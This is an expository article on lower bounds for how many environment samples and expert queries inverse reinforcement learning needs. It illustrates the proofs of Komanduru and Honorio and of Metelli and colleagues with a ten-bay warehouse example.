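# How many expert demonstrations does it take to learn human preferences? Lower bounds and what they imply for learning from human feedback

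## What is being learned, from which data, and how is the cost counted?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what somebody wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score, called the reward, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL starts from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng characterised its solutions in 2000. IRL is attractive because people dislike spelling out their intent and are more comfortable showing what they take to be the right behaviour, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) observe in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Developers of language models use a related method, in which people judge which of two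 answers is better.

Theorists have proved many results about how much human behaviour it takes to learn human preferences, but the results are hard to compare, largely because different theorists count different things.

### A warehouse with ten bays

For example, suppose a driver moves a cart between the ten bays of a small warehouse. At each step the driver picks one of four actions: north, south, east or west. An episode lasts 20 steps. The floor is slippery, so choosing east in bay 4 usually takes the cart to bay 5 but sometimes to bay 9.

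The bay is called the *state*, and the task has S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and a *horizon* of H = 20 steps. Together with the probabilities of moving from bay to bay, these make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next bay depends only on the current bay, the action and possibly the step, not on the cart's earlier route.

A *reward function* scores each action in each state, possibly with a different score at each step. Here it is a table of 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 numbers, which Metelli and colleagues restrict to between −1 and 1. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, which in the warehouse lies between −20 and 20. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action, or a probability for each action, for each of the 200 combinations of bay and step. Because the floor is slippery, the same policy earns different returns on different days, so theorists judge it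 by its *value*, the expected return. An optimal policy has the highest value possible. IRL researchers often also require that no action be better than the policy's own choice in any state at any step, including states that the cart never reaches.

Suppose an experienced driver handles the cart well. She hurries to the loading dock and keeps clear of bay 9, where people work, but nobody has written this down as 800 numbers. A *demonstration* is one recorded episode of her driving, made up of 20 pairs of bay and action.

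### Her actions, her aims or her judgements

One way to use the recordings is to copy the expert. *Imitation learning* aims for a policy that performs about as well as hers, measured by her own unstated reward. The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a rule to the recordings, with the bay as input and her action as output. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning needs no access to the environment.

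IRL aims to learn the reward, given an expert's policy and an MDP with its reward missing. A reward is *feasible* if the expert's policy is optimal under it. There are always many feasible rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is feasible for any expert, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Recent theoretical work therefore tries to recover the whole *feasible reward set* and leaves the choice of a single reward for later.

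Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) argue in *Offline Inverse RL* that IRL is about the expert's intent, while cloning is only about her behaviour. If the company walls off the passage between bays 4 and 5, a copied rule still sends the cart into the wall, but a computer with the right reward can plan a new route to the dock. Copying may be simpler, though, because IRL also requires a model of how the cart moves. Whether a policy is optimal depends on where its actions, and all the alternatives, lead.

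The driver can also judge routes instead of driving them. In preference-based reinforcement learning, she looks at two recorded routes and picks the better one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such pairwise comparisons as an alternative to demonstrations for learning a reward. A demonstration that starts in bay 3 is evidence that her route is better than other routes from bay 3, but it doesn't show whether a day that starts in bay 3 is better than one that starts in bay 7, whereas a comparison can rank any two routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons over all routes leave strictly fewer candidate rewards than optimal demonstrations do.

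That result is about what a full set of comparisons could determine, though. A single comparison has two possible outcomes, so it yields at most one bit of information, while a demonstration records 20 choices among four actions and yields at most 40 bits. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that a preference between two routes usually carries less information than an expert's own route, but that it helps where people find good demonstrations hard to give.

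### Three separate costs

| What one pays for | One unit of it | An example in the warehouse | Does it need a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment sample | One observed transition | "East" out of bay 4 at step 6 leads to bay 9 | No |
| Demonstration | One recorded episode of the expert | The driver's 20 bays and actions on Monday morning | Yes |
| Expert query | The expert's action in one chosen state and step | "You are in bay 9 at step 17. Where do you go?" | Yes |
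| Comparison | One judgement between two options | "Monday's route was better than Tuesday's" | Yes |

Demonstrations and queries both collect the expert's actions, so they count as one cost, and the table has three costs in all. Their relative cost varies. A demonstration yields 20 of the driver's choices, while a query yields one. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) assumes that a query costs at least as much as one more recorded state-action pair, with a multiplier that depends on the application. This seems right for the warehouse, where the driver would be driving anyway and a query about an imaginary bay 9 interrupts the work.

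The gap between the cost of environment samples and the cost of human effort is usually much wider. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration that comparisons can train large systems, describes interactions with the environment as often far cheaper than interactions with people. It reduces the human interaction needed roughly a thousandfold by training a separate model to predict the human's judgements.

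A theorem about one of these costs does not, by itself, imply anything about the others. For example, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies imitation from recordings that show only features of the situations the expert passed through and omit her actions. In this setting, even with unlimited expert data, the learner needs a number of environment interactions that grows as H²/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Even with unlimited interaction, it needs a number of expert samples that grows at the same rate. If the recordings include the actions, the learner may need no interaction, because it can copy the expert directly.

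A single algorithm can also need different numbers of human comparisons and environment trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count the two separately for a reward with d adjustable parameters. Earlier work had asked the human to judge every pair of trajectories, so both counts contained a term of order S²Ad/ε². Zhan and colleagues' algorithm explores first and asks for human comparisons afterwards. This removes the S²Ad/ε² term from the human count, which depends on d and on how weakly a person's choices reflect the reward, but the term remains in the environment count. With d = 5, the factor S²Ad is 2,000 in the warehouse. With 100 bays it would be 200,000, but the number of human comparisons would stay the same.

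Interaction with the environment can replace some expert demonstrations. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) gave several methods the same 64 demonstrations of simulated robots walking. On the hardest body, a humanoid, behavioural cloning scored 343 against the expert's 5,885. Their own method, which also practises in the simulator without seeing any reward, scored 5,816. The difference was much smaller on a simple one-legged hopper, where behavioural cloning scored 2,857, their method 3,451 and the expert 3,609. These are averages over only three runs, but the humanoid gap is unlikely to be noise. Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the amount of both demonstrations and interaction needed. In their analysis, demonstrations help to estimate the reward, while interaction is used to learn the transitions.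 If only one reward is possible, the learner needs no expert data, only interaction.

IRL papers do not always count expert actions separately from next-state samples. In the protocol of Metelli and colleagues, each query returns both the next state and the expert's action, and the sample count is the number of queries. Their well-known lower bound grows polynomially with S, A and H, but the main text assumes the expert's policy is already known, so the bound there concerns next-state samples, which no human has to supply.

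### Accuracy, confidence and what a lower bound claims

Finite data generally can't guarantee an exact answer, so theorists specify how much error to allow and how often a method may exceed it. The accuracy ε is the largest error they will accept. The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable probability that the method exceeds that error, which can happen when the data are misleading by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error must be at most 0.1 with probability at least 95%. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of samples needed to meet this requirement.

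The meaning of ε varies from paper to paper. Metelli and colleagues use it to measure the distance between the true feasible set of rewards and the estimated set. Every reward in each set must have a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε in each of the 800 entries. In imitation learning, ε is the return that the learner may lose relative to the expert. Some of these papers let each step's reward go up to 1, while others let the whole episode's return go up to 1, so Li and colleagues have to rescale ε by a factor of H to compare earlier results with their own. In the warehouse, a loss of 1 point out of a possible 20 is ε = 1 on the first scale and ε = 0.05 on the second. Many bounds contain 1/ε², which is 1 on the first scale and 400 on the second for this same loss, and the bound on the first scale makes up the difference with an extra factor of H² = 400.

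An upper bound on sample complexity shows that a particular method succeeds with a given number of samples. A *lower bound* applies to every method, including those nobody has invented yet. It means that for each method, there is at least one problem in the class on which the method needs at least a given number of samples. A lower bound can't hold for every problem taken singly, because a method could guess the answer to any one problem without data. A program that always outputs "go north" is perfect in a warehouse where north is always right. So theorists build a family of problems that look nearly alike and prove that no method can do well on all of them. The proof doesn't show how hard the other problems are, and they may be most of the problems anyone cares about. Metelli and colleagues call their own bound worst-case and list a version that adapts to the problem at hand as an open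 question.

### Estimating a coin

Most of the 1/ε² terms in this field come from the problem of telling two coins apart. One lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability 1/2 − ε. Somebody tosses one of them T times and has to say which it is.

In T tosses, the average number of heads is T/2 + εT for one coin and T/2 − εT for the other. Chance typically moves the number by about √T/2. The shift of εT is larger than this once T exceeds 1/(4ε²). Guessing the coin from the majority result is right 99% of the time after about 1.35/ε² tosses, which is roughly 135 for ε = 0.1 and 13,500 for ε = 0.01.

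Perhaps a cleverer rule could manage with far fewer? *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, has a short proof that none can. It works for a fair coin against a slightly biased one, and the same steps apply here:

1. Any rule, however clever, amounts to a list of toss sequences after which the answer is "the high coin". If the rule is right 99 times in 100, this list has probability at least 0.99 under the high coin and at most 0.01 under the low one. The difference is 0.98.
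2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For one toss of these two coins it is about 8ε², and it adds up over independent tosses, so for T tosses it is about 8ε²T.
3. Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a cap. No list of sequences can differ in probability between the coins by more than the square root of half the divergence, which is 2ε√T.
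4. For 2ε√T to reach 0.98, T has to be at least about 0.24/ε².

The constant is smaller than the majority rule's 1.35, but the dependence on ε is the same, and no method can avoid it. The textbook also proves that finding the one slightly better coin among K takes on the order of K/ε² tosses.

The warehouse has many such coins. One is whether going "east" from bay 4 leads to bay 5 or bay 9, and each environment sample is a toss. There are 40 state-action pairs, so there are 40 coins, or 800 if the floor behaves differently at each step. This is why the bounds depend on S and A. A driver who picks her route partly at random also acts like a coin, as does a judge whose verdict on the same two routes varies from day to day.

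### Covering a map

Suppose instead that the driver always does the same thing in the same bay at the same step. Then one observation at a given bay and step shows what she does there, and a second adds nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that for a perfectly rational expert, seeing each state once is enough to determine the optimal policy. A learner that can choose its queries therefore needs 10 if the driver's choice depends only on the bay, and 200 if it also depends on the step. Neither number depends on ε.

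It comes back when the learner cannot query the driver and has to wait for each bay to turn up in the recordings. A bay that the driver visits in a fraction p of her episodes is absent from all N recordings with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a new episode leads to that bay and that no recording includes it is therefore p(1 − p)^N. This product is small for common bays, which the recordings almost surely include, and for very rare bays, which new episodes seldom visit. It is largest when p is close to 1/N, and is never more than 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.72. Across ten bays, the chance of being in an unrecorded bay at any given step is at most about 3.7/N. Getting this chance below ε takes about 3.7/ε demonstrations, which is 37 for ε = 0.1 and 370 for ε = 0.01.

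A tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as much data when the learner must cover the possible situations, and a hundred times as much when it must estimate a bias. Only these growth rates can be compared, not the totals, because ε measures a missed probability in the first case and a bias in the second. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces all of the learner's shortfall to trajectories that enter states missing from the expert's data, which is why its guarantee improves as 1/N with N demonstrations. Apart from that result for small tabular tasks, Li and colleagues report the same split across the imitation literature: 1/ε for deterministic experts and 1/ε² for experts who act at random.

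The number of demonstrations needed can depend as much on the method as on the expert. When a consistent driver works on a slippery floor, cloning matches her actions, so it only needs demonstrations that cover the situations she encounters. Methods that match how often she visits each bay must estimate those frequencies, which vary between demonstrations because the floor is slippery. Li and colleagues find that their own frequency-matching method needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations in this case.

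### Three ways of getting data

The assumption most favorable to the learner is that it can query any state as often as it likes. For example, it can place the cart in bay 4 at step 17, choose east and see what happens. Theorists call this a *generative model*, and in practice it means a simulator. Metelli and colleagues assume the learner can query both the environment and the expert this way. Lazzati and colleagues object that such free access is far from realistic in most applications.

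A more modest arrangement is exploration by episodes, in which the learner can't choose where the cart starts and has to drive to a remote bay to see what happens there. Some bays may be nearly out of reach, so no sensible number of episodes will determine every one of the 800 rewards. Metelli and colleagues note that the definition of success therefore has to change. Errors now count in proportion to how often some policy could run into them, so a mistake about a bay that no policy reaches doesn't count.

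Often the learner has only a fixed set of existing recordings. What it can learn then depends mainly on *coverage*, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that the learned policy will visit. Lazzati and colleagues point out that if nobody ever drove west out of bay 7, even infinitely many recordings from the same drivers would not show where that leads. The feasible set depends on where every action leads, so it can't be learned from such data. They instead aim to learn two sets that can be, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. Zhao and colleagues give a guarantee for fixed recordings that requires more of them as coverage gets worse.

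When the goal is only to match the expert's return, giving the learner more freedom does not always reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Rajaraman and colleagues compare a learner that has N fixed recordings with one that runs N episodes in the environment and can question the expert along the way, and the worst-case guarantee is the same for both. The questions do not help in the worst case because the hard problems are full of states that N episodes never reach, and the learner can only ask about states it reaches. Knowing the transition probabilities in advance does help, even though they contain no information about the expert.

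## What do the lower bounds for inverse reinforcement learning prove?

The two main lower bounds for IRL both apply to a learner that already knows what the expert does and must learn how the environment behaves. Their proofs construct families of problems that have the same expert behavior and differ only in the effects of actions the expert never takes.

### A bound for rewards that depend only on the state

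Komanduru and Honorio proved the earlier bound in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They study tasks in which the reward depends only on the state, so the warehouse driver would care which bay she is in but not which way she drove. The tasks have no horizon, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

They also assume a margin, meaning that under some reward the expert's action beats every alternative by at least β in every state, measured by the expected value of the next state. For example, suppose east and north out of bay 4 both lead to either the dock or bay 9, and the driver always goes east. If north reaches the dock 50% of the time and east 50.1%, her choice implies that the dock is worth at least as much as bay 9. If east reaches the dock only 49.9% of the time, the same choice implies the opposite,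 so an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the conclusion. Metelli and colleagues use an example like this to show that two sets of state-only rewards can be a distance of 1 apart, on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the difference in transition probabilities. Without a margin, no finite number of samples is enough to guarantee a correct reward.

The proof uses a family of problems with two actions. The expert always takes the first action, which sends her to any of the S states with equal probability. The second action's probabilities are slightly unequal, in a way that varies from problem to problem. The simplest version has S problems, each with its own reward. Komanduru and Honorio choose the second action's probabilities so that each reward makes the expert's action optimal in its own problem and in no other. A learner that returns a correct reward has therefore identified which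 of the S problems it faces.

Fano's inequality limits how well any learner can identify the problem. If N problems are equally likely, the learner names the wrong one with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log N, where I is the information the data give about the problem and the logarithms are natural. Here N = S, so the learner needs information proportional to log S. The tilts must be small because probabilities can't be negative, so each observed transition gives at most about 3.4/S units of information. The learner therefore needs on the order of S log S transitions.

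The constants are small, so the formula gives a trajectory of about 47 steps for 100 states and 810 for 1,000 states. With a shorter trajectory, any method picks the wrong problem at least half of the time, on average over the family. Metelli and colleagues describe the bound as a number of trajectories, but in the proof it is the length of a single trajectory.

A recording of the expert's own behaviour would not help in these problems, because her action has the same effect in all of them. Only transitions that follow the other action are informative.

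Two years earlier, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proved an upper bound for the same kind of task. Its method takes the expert's policy as given and estimates the transition probabilities from sampled trajectories. It then looks for the reward with the smallest total size under which the expert's action beats every other action by a fixed amount in every state. On the order of (S²/β²) log(SA) samples are enough. In tests on 30 randomly generated tasks, the method found a correct reward almost every time once it had about that many samples, while the linear program that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 did much worse.

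The S² in this bound somewhat understates how fast it grows with S. Komanduru and Honorio assume that the learner can reach each state from the starting state in one step with probability at least α, and the full bound contains a factor of 1/α. These S probabilities add up to at most 1, so α can't exceed 1/S and the bound grows at least as fast as S³.

For a given margin, the lower bound is of order log S/(S²β²), smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about S⁴. With seven states, seven actions and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while (S²/β²) log(SA) is about 19 million. Komanduru and Honorio simulated this case in 2021 with five IRL methods. All five failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and their success rates improved only well above it.

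### Every reward that fits the behaviour

Metelli and colleagues object that Komanduru and Honorio's bound concerns picking one reward from a finite list. They instead study estimating the whole feasible set, an approach still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible set to several imperfect demonstrators, with experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

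A formula describes the feasible set exactly. A reward r is feasible if and only if there are two tables of numbers, V and A, for which

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Aₕ(s, a)

holds in every state s, for every action a, at every step h. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there. Vₕ(s) is the return that the expert can expect from state s onwards, and it is zero after the last step. Aₕ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. It is never negative, and it is zero for any action that the expert takes.

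For a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation, the formula works as a recipe for constructing rewards. There are 200 combinations of bay and step, and she takes one action in each. Choose any rewards for these 200 actions. Working backwards from step 20, they determine all 200 values of V. Each of the other 600 rewards then has a cap, and it can be any number between −1 and that cap. (If a cap falls below −1, the 200 choices don't work.)

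The caps depend on where the other actions lead. Suppose that at step 19 in bay 4 the driver goes east, which leads to bay 5 with probability 0.8 and to bay 9 with probability 0.2. If bay 5 is worth 1 at step 20 and bay 9 is worth −1, going east has an expected future value of 0.6. If north leads to bay 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to bay 9, its expected future value is 0.8. The driver still prefers east, so the reward for going north must be at least 0.2 lower than the reward for going east. A learner who thinks north leads to bay 5 with probability 0.8 would set the cap 0.2 too high.

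This error comes from a misjudged probability for an action the driver never took, and it grows with the time remaining. At step 1 there are 19 steps still to come, so the values of two bays can differ by as much as 38, and the same error of 0.1 in a probability could move the cap by 3.8.

To place a cap within ε, the learner has to know the transition probabilities to within about ε/H. Estimating a coin's bias that precisely takes on the order of H²/ε² tosses, and there are S × A × H combinations of state, action and step to estimate. Multiplying the two gives H³SA/ε², which roughly explains the main factors in the bound.

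### The distance between two sets of rewards

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimate by the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set of rewards and the estimated one. This is the farthest that any reward in either set lies from the closest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry.

Both directions are necessary. A method that returned every possible reward would perfectly satisfy the requirement that each true reward has a close counterpart in the estimate. A method that returned only the all-zero reward, which is always feasible, would perfectly satisfy the requirement that each estimated reward has a close counterpart among the true rewards.

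With this distance, small errors in the transition probabilities lead to small errors in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues prove that, if the expert's policy is known, the distance between the sets is at most about 2H times the largest error in the transition probabilities, where each error is the sum of the differences over all next states. The guarantee depends on allowing every reward between −1 and 1. It fails for state-only rewards and for rewards that can't vary from step to step. In the dock example, a small difference between the rewards for east and north could have made up for the 0.2-point error, but state-only rewards don't allow that difference.

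### The theorem

The main result of Metelli and colleagues is a lower bound on the expected number of samples for any method that gets within ε of the feasible set with probability at least 1 − δ. If the transition probabilities can vary from step to step, there is a problem on which the method needs at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² and 1/1024 becomes 1/512. The theorem applies when δ is at most 1/32 and the task has at least nine states, two actions and 12 steps. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits this as the first minimax lower bound for estimating the feasible set, which means a bound on how well the best possible method does on its hardest problem.

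The warehouse has S = 10, A = 4 and H = 20. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, H³SA/ε² is 32 million. Dividing by 1,024 gives 31,250, and multiplying by the last bracket, 2.3 + 2 = 4.3, gives a lower bound of about 134,000 samples. If the warehouse floor behaves the same way at every step, the bound is about 13,400.

The main theorem assumes the expert's policy is known, so these 134,000 samples include no human behaviour. An appendix separately covers how many samples it takes to learn an unknown policy.

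### One slightly tilted action

The proof combines two families of hard problems. The first produces the log(1/δ) part of the bound, and it fits the warehouse's dimensions exactly.

1. The cart starts in a waiting area, where it stays for a random number of steps. It then passes through a hub, which sends it to one of six bays with equal probability. It can arrive in a bay at any step from 3 to 12.
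2. From a bay, every action leads to one of two dead ends, Plus and Minus, with probability ½ each. The cart stays there until the end of the episode.
3. The expert always takes the same action, a₀, in every state.
4. There may be a single exception. In one bay, at one step, one of the three other actions may lead to Plus with probability ½ + ε′ instead of ½.

With the waiting area, the hub and the two dead ends, this makes ten states. The learner has to find out whether the exception exists, because it changes the feasible set. Suppose that Plus gives a reward of −1 per step and Minus gives +1. With eight steps left, the tilted action lowers the expected return by 2ε′ × 8 = 16ε′, so the expert would still choose a₀ if the tilted action's own reward were 16ε′ higher than a₀'s. Without the tilt, a₀'s reward has to be at least as high as the other action's. Turning the first kind of reward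 into the second requires moving both entries by 8ε′, so the two feasible sets are at least 8ε′ apart.

If ε′ = 0.025, the two sets are 0.2 apart. No estimate can be less than 0.1 from both, so a learner whose error is below 0.1 has also worked out whether the tilt exists. This is the problem of telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. Metelli and colleagues use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which gives a better bound than Pinsker's inequality when δ is small, to show that the learner has to try the suspicious action at least log(1/(4δ))/(8ε′²) times, or about 644 times in the warehouse.

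Now suppose there is no exception. The learner still has to rule out a tilt for each combination of six bays, three actions and ten steps. That makes 180 candidates with 644 samples each, or about 116,000 samples in total.

This construction also explains the three factors of H. The cart stays in a dead end for the rest of the episode, so a small tilt affects many steps' worth of reward. ε′ can therefore be as small as about ε/H, which contributes H² to the number of samples. The exception could also occur at any of about H/2 steps, which contributes the third factor. If the transition probabilities can't vary by step, there are only 18 candidates, but the tilt the learner has to detect is smaller, and each candidate takes about 2,900 samples, for a total of about 52,000.

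### Many patterns of small tilts

The second family produces the part of the bound that grows with S². It replaces the two dead ends with many. Action a₀ leads to each dead end with equal probability. Every other action multiplies the probability of half the dead ends by 1 + ε′ and the probability of the other half by 1 − ε′, for a small ε′. A pattern of pluses and minuses specifies which dead ends become more likely, and each combination of bay, action and step has its own pattern.

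Many of these patterns are nearly the same, and telling them apart would not matter much. Metelli and colleagues therefore select a packing, a subset in which any two patterns differ in at least a fixed share of places. With m dead ends, the packing still contains at least 2^(m/5) patterns, which is more than a million for m = 100.

Each pattern in the packing leads to a noticeably different feasible set because the learner has to be accurate about every possible reward, including one tailored to the pattern. That reward is −1 in the dead ends that the action favours and +1 in the others, so the effects of the small tilts add up. Under most other rewards, many of them would cancel out.

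The learner therefore has to identify the right pattern, which takes about m/5 bits of information for every combination of bay, action and step. This is more than checking for a single tilt, which is a yes-or-no question. Each sample yields at most 2ε′² units of information. By Fano's inequality, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to S/ε′² for each of about SAH combinations. Since ε′ is again proportional to ε/H, the total is of order H³S²A/ε².

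The published constant for this part is less reliable than the growth rate. Of the 134,000 samples in the warehouse, about 72,000 come from the log(1/δ) term and 62,500 from the S term. The proof of the S term requires at least 16 states and 131 steps, which the warehouse doesn't have. Its final constant, 1/5120, is also several hundred times larger than the previous line of the proof supports. The theorem adds the two terms, but the argument only justifies averaging them. These problems don't change how the bound grows with S, A, H and ε. For the warehouse, the safest figure is 116,000, which comes directly from the tilted-action construction and happens to be close to the theorem's 134,000.

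### The expert does the same thing in every problem

| Proof | What the expert does | Where her action leads | What varies between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | Always the first action | Every state, with equal probability | Where the other action leads |
| Metelli and colleagues, tilted action | Always a₀ | Plus or Minus, with equal probability | Whether one other action is tilted, and which |
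| Metelli and colleagues, patterns | Always a₀ | Every dead end, with equal probability | The pattern for each other action |

In all three families, the expert's demonstrations have exactly the same distribution in every problem. A million days of recorded driving in the warehouse would show the driver choosing a₀ and the cart ending up in Plus about half of the time, whether or not any other action was tilted. The learner would still have to try the other actions.

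The sample counts in these theorems are therefore not estimates of how many demonstrations a learner needs. A learner with 134,000 demonstrations and no other data could not solve the tilted-action problems, but one with a good simulator and full knowledge of the driver's habits could solve them without any further contact with her.

### Sampling everything equally often

Metelli and colleagues also show that a simple method matches the growth rate of their lower bound. In each round, it takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step, which is 800 samples in the warehouse, and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. It then calculates how large the error in the feasible set could still be. When that possible error is below ε everywhere, it stops and returns the feasible set that corresponds to its estimates. If the expert's policy is known, the method doesn't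 need to observe the expert.

The number of samples is at most

(8H³SA/ε²) × (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C),

where C is a logarithmic factor, about 14.6 in the warehouse. This grows in the same way as the lower bound, apart from logarithms, so no other method can improve on the dependence on S, A, H or ε in the worst case.

Both bounds imply that doubling the horizon multiplies the worst-case number of samples by about eight, but for the warehouse they differ by more than five orders of magnitude. The upper bound is about 36 billion samples, or 1.8 billion if the floor behaves the same at every step. The constant is 8 in the upper bound and 1/1024 in the lower bound, and the logarithms account for most of the remaining gap.

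### Which assumptions make the numbers large

The extra factor of S arises because the learner must know the transition probabilities well enough for every possible reward, including the worst case. Earlier analyses of the feasible set compared the estimate with one chosen pair of rewards, and Metelli and colleagues report that the sample complexities in those analyses grew with SA instead of S²A. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves a similar result for the related task of checking how well given rewards fit the expert. The bound for checking a single reward is of order (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ), and the additional S appears when the learner must be able to check any reward.

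The theorem also requires the same accuracy everywhere, so an error in a bay that the cart visits once a year counts as much as an error at the dock. In the tilted-action problems, the learner has to check all 180 candidates equally carefully, even though the cart passes through only one bay per episode. Someone who only wanted the cart to perform well on a normal day would care much less about most of those candidates.

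It is less clear how demanding ε = 0.1 is, because it bounds the error in each individual reward, and these errors can add up over an episode. Metelli and colleagues show that planning with a reward that is within ε of the true one in every entry loses at most 2Hε in return. In the warehouse, this bound is 4 points on a scale from −20 to 20. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way would require ε = 0.0025, and therefore 1,600 times as many samples. However, Metelli and colleagues leave open how many samples are necessary to find a good policy rather than an accurate set of rewards.

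### The same bound without an expert

Reward-free exploration, a reinforcement learning problem that involves no expert, has nearly the same lower bound. The learner first explores an environment without a reward. It then receives an arbitrary reward and has to find a policy within ε of optimal without exploring further.

When Metelli and colleagues published their theorem, the best lower bound for reward-free exploration was smaller than theirs. It had S/H where the IRL bound has S, so IRL looked like the harder problem by up to a factor of H. Lazzati and colleagues then improved the bound for reward-free exploration to

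(H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)),

up to a constant. This has the same form as the IRL bound, and an existing algorithm called RF-Express matches it apart from logarithmic factors.

The two formulas use different units. Lazzati and colleagues count episodes of H transitions, while Metelli and colleagues count single transitions. Also, ε is the loss in return over an episode in reward-free exploration, but the error in a single reward in the IRL theorem. So the results don't imply that the two problems need the same number of samples.

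The similarity is still informative, because the proofs use the same kinds of hard problem. In both cases, the learner has to explore the environment well enough to handle any reward. Lazzati and colleagues rely on this connection in their IRL algorithm, which explores with a reward-free method and uses the expert's demonstrations only afterwards, to estimate how well the expert does under each candidate reward. They prove that in small tabular tasks, the algorithm's number of exploration episodes is still the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

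## How much of that cost falls on the human expert?

The 134,000 samples in the warehouse are all observations of where actions lead, because the main theorem assumes the learner already knows the driver's policy. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows every transition probability and has to find out what the expert does. For the warehouse, the lower bound is then about 400 questions to the driver, and it doesn't depend on ε.

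### Whether she takes an action, not how often

An optimal expert can vary her choices when two actions are equally good. Suppose that from bay 4, at step 6, the driver goes east three times out of four and north otherwise. An optimal policy never includes an inferior action, so a single trip north shows that north is exactly as good as east. If she never went north, the learner could conclude only that north is no better than east. Her exact frequencies give the learner no further information, so a driver who splits her choices evenly has the same feasible set as one who splits them three to one.

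The learner therefore needs only a list of the actions that the driver ever takes in each bay at each step. If it knows that she always takes the same action in a given bay at a given step, it needs one query per combination, or 200 in total. Otherwise, the queries may miss an action that she takes only occasionally. No practical number of queries can rule out an action that she takes once in a billion visits, so Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert takes each action either never or with probability at least π_min, a known constant.

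With π_min = 0.25, the chance of missing the northern route in n visits is at most 0.75ⁿ. That is 24% after five visits, 6% after ten and about 1% after 16. In general, pushing this chance down to δ takes

n = log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min))

visits.

### Seventy places to hide a habit

This calculation shows how many visits are enough to observe one action. To show that no method can work with far fewer, Metelli and colleagues build a family of problems in which the transitions are always the same and only the expert differs. With the warehouse's dimensions, the cart starts in a waiting area and passes through a hub to one of seven bays, where it can arrive at any step from 3 to 12. Whatever the driver does there, the cart moves on to a final state and stays. She always chooses the same action, a₀, except that in one bay, at one step, she may choose a certain other action a quarter of the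 time.

If the exception exists, both actions are optimal there, and since they lead to the same place, they must have the same reward. If it doesn't exist, a₀ can have reward 1 and the other action reward −1. The closest table with equal rewards for the two actions has 0 for both, so it differs by 1 in each entry. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart, however rarely she takes the second action.

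ε drops out because a learner whose error is below ½ has already determined whether the exception exists, so it has nothing more to learn to reach an error of 0.001. In the tilted-action problems, by contrast, a smaller tilt brought the two feasible sets closer together, so greater accuracy required more samples.

Now suppose that she never varies. Every answer is a₀, and the learner has to keep asking until such a run of identical answers would be very unlikely if the exception existed. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, this takes at least log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) queries on average, or about 11 for δ = 0.01. There are 70 combinations of bay and step to check, so the total is about 780. The published theorem rounds this down to a simpler formula,

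SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min))),

which gives 400. If her policy is the same at every step, the formula becomes S log(1/δ) / (4 log(1/(1 − π_min))), which gives 40. (Two lines of the printed proof contain a stray 1/ε², apparently left over from the main theorem. The argument doesn't produce it, and the theorem doesn't include it.)

The number depends heavily on the rarest thing the driver does:

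| Her rarest choice (π_min) | Visits to see it once with 99% probability | Lower bound on queries in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7 | 170 |
| 1 in 4 | 16 | 400 |
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 11,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 115,000 |

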